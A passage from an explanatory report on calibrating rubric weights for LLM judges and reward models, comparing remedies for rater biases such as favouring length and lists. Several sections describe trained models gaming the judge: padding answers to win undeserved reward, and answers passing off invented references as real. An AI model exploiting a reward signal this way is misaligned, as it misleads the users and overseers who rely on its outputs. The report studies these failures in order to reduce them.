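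This is strong evidence that the method makes judges more like the people who supplied the labels, but the method does not remove those people's biases. In Search Arena, the longer of two otherwise evenly matched answers had up to a 58% chance of winning, and a judge calibrated to those votes should favour it to the same degree. If a developer had dropped the length term from a rubric, the rubric would favour long answers less than the raters do. It would therefore appear miscalibrated, and multicalibration would restore the preference for length. The paper acknowledges that CallM inherits the limitations of its labels.

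Calibrating to expert labels would avoid this if the experts had better judgment, but the method works best with a lot of data. After correction, the error linked to answer order was still 13.4% on the smallest dataset, which had 709 comparisons judged by experts, compared with 2.8% on the largest, which had 73,900 pairs.

### Train on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their four reward models with extra training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the preferred answer unchanged and labeled it better than the altered one. They then trained the models further on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

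Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results differed widely between features. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so the models did not become worse in general.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) |
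|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The models' preference for lists already roughly matched people's, so training them against lists moved them away from human preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. An owner might welcome it if they regard lists as decoration, but not if they want the model to match users' preferences. Each added pair trains the model against the feature, so the owner has to decide whether the feature is unwanted before creating the data.

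The method suits reward models better than fitted rubrics. A reward model takes the whole text as input and can learn to ignore padding, but a rubric's weights are fitted using only the item scores. Padding doesn't change those scores if the judge scores correctly, so the new pair adds no information about the weights.

If the judge overrates the accuracy of padded answers, the extra pairs make the weights worse. The losing answers have higher accuracy scores, so accuracy predicts the labels less well and its weight falls. These pairs are more useful for retraining the judge. Correcting the weights requires pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is more thorough.

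### Rely less on the labels

In his 1979 paper, Dawes argued that equal weights often predict an outcome in new cases about as well as fitted weights do, and better than experts' overall impressions. He assumed that someone who knows the subject has chosen the predictors and knows which direction is good for each. When predictors correlate positively, quite different sets of positive weights produce similar totals, so the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Doubtful labels strengthen the case for equal weights, because these weights are not fitted to the raters' choices and so cannot be affected by a taste the raters share.

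A developer can also use shrinkage, which moves each fitted weight part of the way towards a value set in advance, such as an equal weight or one chosen by experts. The table shows the effect of shrinkage in the worked example, with each set of weights rescaled to sum to one.

| Weights (accuracy, thoroughness) | Agreement with labels | Agreement with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted (0.35, 0.65) | 86.1% | 82.4% |
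| Halfway (0.43, 0.57) | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| Equal (0.50, 0.50) | 84.3% | 89.9% |

Moving the weights halfway lowers agreement with the labels by half a point and raises agreement with true quality by almost four points. But developers usually choose the amount of shrinkage by testing on held-out labels, and with plenty of data they would choose none. The best setting for EcomWriteBench, for instance, had no shrinkage towards the global weights. Shrinkage chosen this way protects against small samples but not against contamination. For that, the owner has to decide how far to trust the raters, or estimate it from a sample of better labels.

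Equal weights do well here partly because the owner's weights are fairly close to equal. Equal weights would be a poor starting point for a rubric with ten items on presentation and one on accuracy.

### Infer importance from the request

The method of Yang and colleagues, published in October 2026, sets weights from the user's request and the rubric alone. A language model compares each pair of items in both orders, and one item counts as more important only if both verdicts agree. The more important item should then weigh a fixed α times as much as the other. If the verdicts are badly inconsistent, for example because they rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the model reconsiders them. The final weights are those that best match all the ratios.

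In the earlier question about the capital of France, correctness should outrank both the heading and the friendly closing line, which might tie with each other. With α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the two answers tie. The verdicts determine the order of importance, but the size of the differences depends on α, which the developer picks.

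Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate their method's relative gains over equal weights (at most 5.79%). Asking a language model directly for numerical weights worked less well than their method, and did worse than equal weights on two of the six benchmarks.

The evaluation still measured agreement with preference labels, so raters' tastes may have influenced the choice of method and settings even though they did not directly set the weights. JudgeBench is a partial exception, because its labels depend on whether an answer is objectively correct. The gain on JudgeBench was a modest 2.1 points, but it is harder to explain by raters' taste for style.

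A model can still learn to write at length when the weights are set without labels. Yang and colleagues trained a small language model with several sets of weights as rewards and tested the results on AlpacaEval.

| Weights used in training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.8% | 30.1% |
| Equal | 40.3% | 33.8% |
| From comparisons of importance | 42.8% | 37.7% |

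With equal weights, the model gained 12.5 points, but only 3.8 after the adjustment for length. With weights from the comparisons, it gained 15.0 points, or 7.6 after the adjustment. The adjustment may have wrongly removed some credit for useful content. Neither set of weights came from preference labels, so any undeserved reward for length must have come from the items or the judge.

Yang and colleagues also warn that a language model may lack the knowledge to judge which items matter in fields such as healthcare, where they suggest using experts' comparisons.

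### How good are expert weights?

Experts may also set the weights badly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks. A panel of five voted on whether each item was essential. Aich and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the items' weights and their votes, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

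The mean correlation was 0.195. It was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where it was defined, so items with fewer votes tended to have larger weights in those 10. The correlation was undefined for the other 12 rubrics because all items in each one received the same number of votes.

This is weak evidence that the experts were wrong. The panel was five personas simulated by GPT-5.5, so the study compares human experts with a language model and gives no independent reason to prefer the model. "Essential" is also a yes-or-no judgment, so two essential items can deserve very different weights. The ten negative rubrics may not all be backwards either, because in a rubric with a dozen items, a true correlation of 0.2 would come out negative by chance about a quarter of the time.

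However, the study also found that the experts gave, on average, 83.5% of the weight to items that most of the panel considered essential. They seem to have distinguished essential from optional items fairly well and differed from the panel mainly on the order within each group.

Imperfect expert weights can still be better than contaminated ones. In the worked example, an expert who overrates accuracy and sets the weights at 0.80 and 0.20 agrees with true quality on 96% of pairs. An expert who reverses the order, with weights of 0.30 and 0.70, agrees on 80%, slightly less than the contaminated fit. An owner who uses expert weights should therefore have several experts set them independently, then look into any item whose rank varies widely among them.

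### Improve the labels

Most of the remedies so far compensate for flaws in the preference labels without replacing them. Fitting the weights to a better criterion would remove the cause of the contamination, and only a better criterion can reveal errors that the original raters never noticed.

Experts can rate the answers on each rubric item separately before they choose a winner. This makes them consider accuracy even when neither answer looks wrong, and researchers can check the judge's item scores against their ratings. However, the ratings do not supply weights, because they do not show how much accuracy should count relative to tone.

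Another way is to remove the nuisance feature before raters see the answers. A developer can strip out headings, lists and bold type so that raters cannot reward them. Length cannot be hidden, but the developer can pair answers of equal length. In the example, the fit then gives weights of 0.35 and 0.30, the same as fitting a length term and then dropping it, but without assuming that each extra unit of length has the same effect. Hiding the formatting would be a mistake where it is part of the task, as in product feeds.

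Helping raters check facts addresses the deficiency. In the example, if raters notice every error but still favor length, agreement with true quality rises to 92%, the same as when only the length bias is removed. Both changes are needed to produce the owner's weights. The study by Jain and colleagues suggests that an AI assistant should show raters evidence but not its own verdict.

The main obstacle is time. Feng and colleagues' researchers needed roughly ten minutes per pair when the two answers were similar. At that rate, checking all 18,780 unanimous pairs in EcomWriteBench would take more than 3,000 hours, while checking 500 would take about 83.

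### Combine cheap and audited labels

A small audited sample can correct a large unaudited one, as in Egami and Shin's study of online complaints. A simple version for rubric weights has four steps.

1. Fit the weights to the cheap labels on all pairs.
2. Choose some pairs at random and have experts label them as well.
3. On those pairs alone, fit the weights once to the expert labels and once to the cheap labels.
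4. Add the difference between these two fits to the weights from the first step.

Suppose fitting to the cheap labels on all pairs gives accuracy a weight of 0.30. On the audited pairs, the fitted weight is 0.74 with the expert labels and 0.33 with the cheap labels. Adding the difference of 0.41 to the original 0.30 gives a corrected weight of 0.71. If the audited sample happened to make accuracy look a little too important, both fits on that sample should share part of the error, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part.

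The ordinary raters' cheap labels may add less than their number suggests. Suppose each group in the worked example rates how much better one answer is, and their ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 500 expert labels alone, the 95% interval for the thoroughness weight would run from 0.21 to 0.39. The four-step correction would widen it to about 0.17 to 0.43, because it adds the ordinary raters' random errors without cancelling any of the experts' errors.

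Cheap labels help when both groups respond to something the items miss, such as humour. The cheap labels then share some of the apparently random variation in the expert labels, and the subtraction removes it. A developer can check how closely the two sets of labels agree after accounting for the items, and use only the expert labels if the agreement is weak. A rubric with 15 or more items needs more expert labels than this two-item example, especially if the items are strongly correlated.

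### Edit the weights by hand

The simplest correction is to replace the fitted weights with the ones the owner wants. This solves the problem completely in the example, but only because the owner knows the right weights and the judge scores both items correctly.

Owners can also add rules that a weighted sum cannot express. Some early ARGO rubrics for the policy experts' reward model capped the overall score at 3 if an answer presented invented references as real, so that good headings and a pleasant tone could not compensate for a fabricated source. The search later dropped most of these caps, and agreement with the reward model improved. Sodhi and colleagues consider the caps brittle and easy to misapply. But raters often miss invented references, so agreement with their preferences is a poor reason to remove this cap. An owner might restore it and test whether the judge applies it correctly.

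Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether removing an unwanted preference from a learned rubric reliably improves the behaviour of a model trained on it. They call for experiments in which researchers edit a rubric, train a model with it, and measure both the targeted behaviour and any new faults.

The doubt is strongest for rubrics like ARGO's, which a judge reads and applies as a whole. Judges in PReMISE agreed with preference labels about equally often with and without a rubric, so deleting a sentence that praises confident answers from the rubric may not stop a judge from favouring them. Editing a fitted weight changes the total score by a known amount, but the effect on training still depends on how the judge scores the items.

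If the judge raises the accuracy score by half a unit for each unit of length, an accuracy weight of 0.30 gives a model 0.15 points for each unit of padding. Raising the weight to 0.70, as the owner wants, increases this to 0.35, so an edit meant to make the model more accurate more than doubles the reward for padding. Before raising any weight, a developer should score padded and unpadded versions of the same answers and correct the judge if it gives the padded ones higher accuracy scores.
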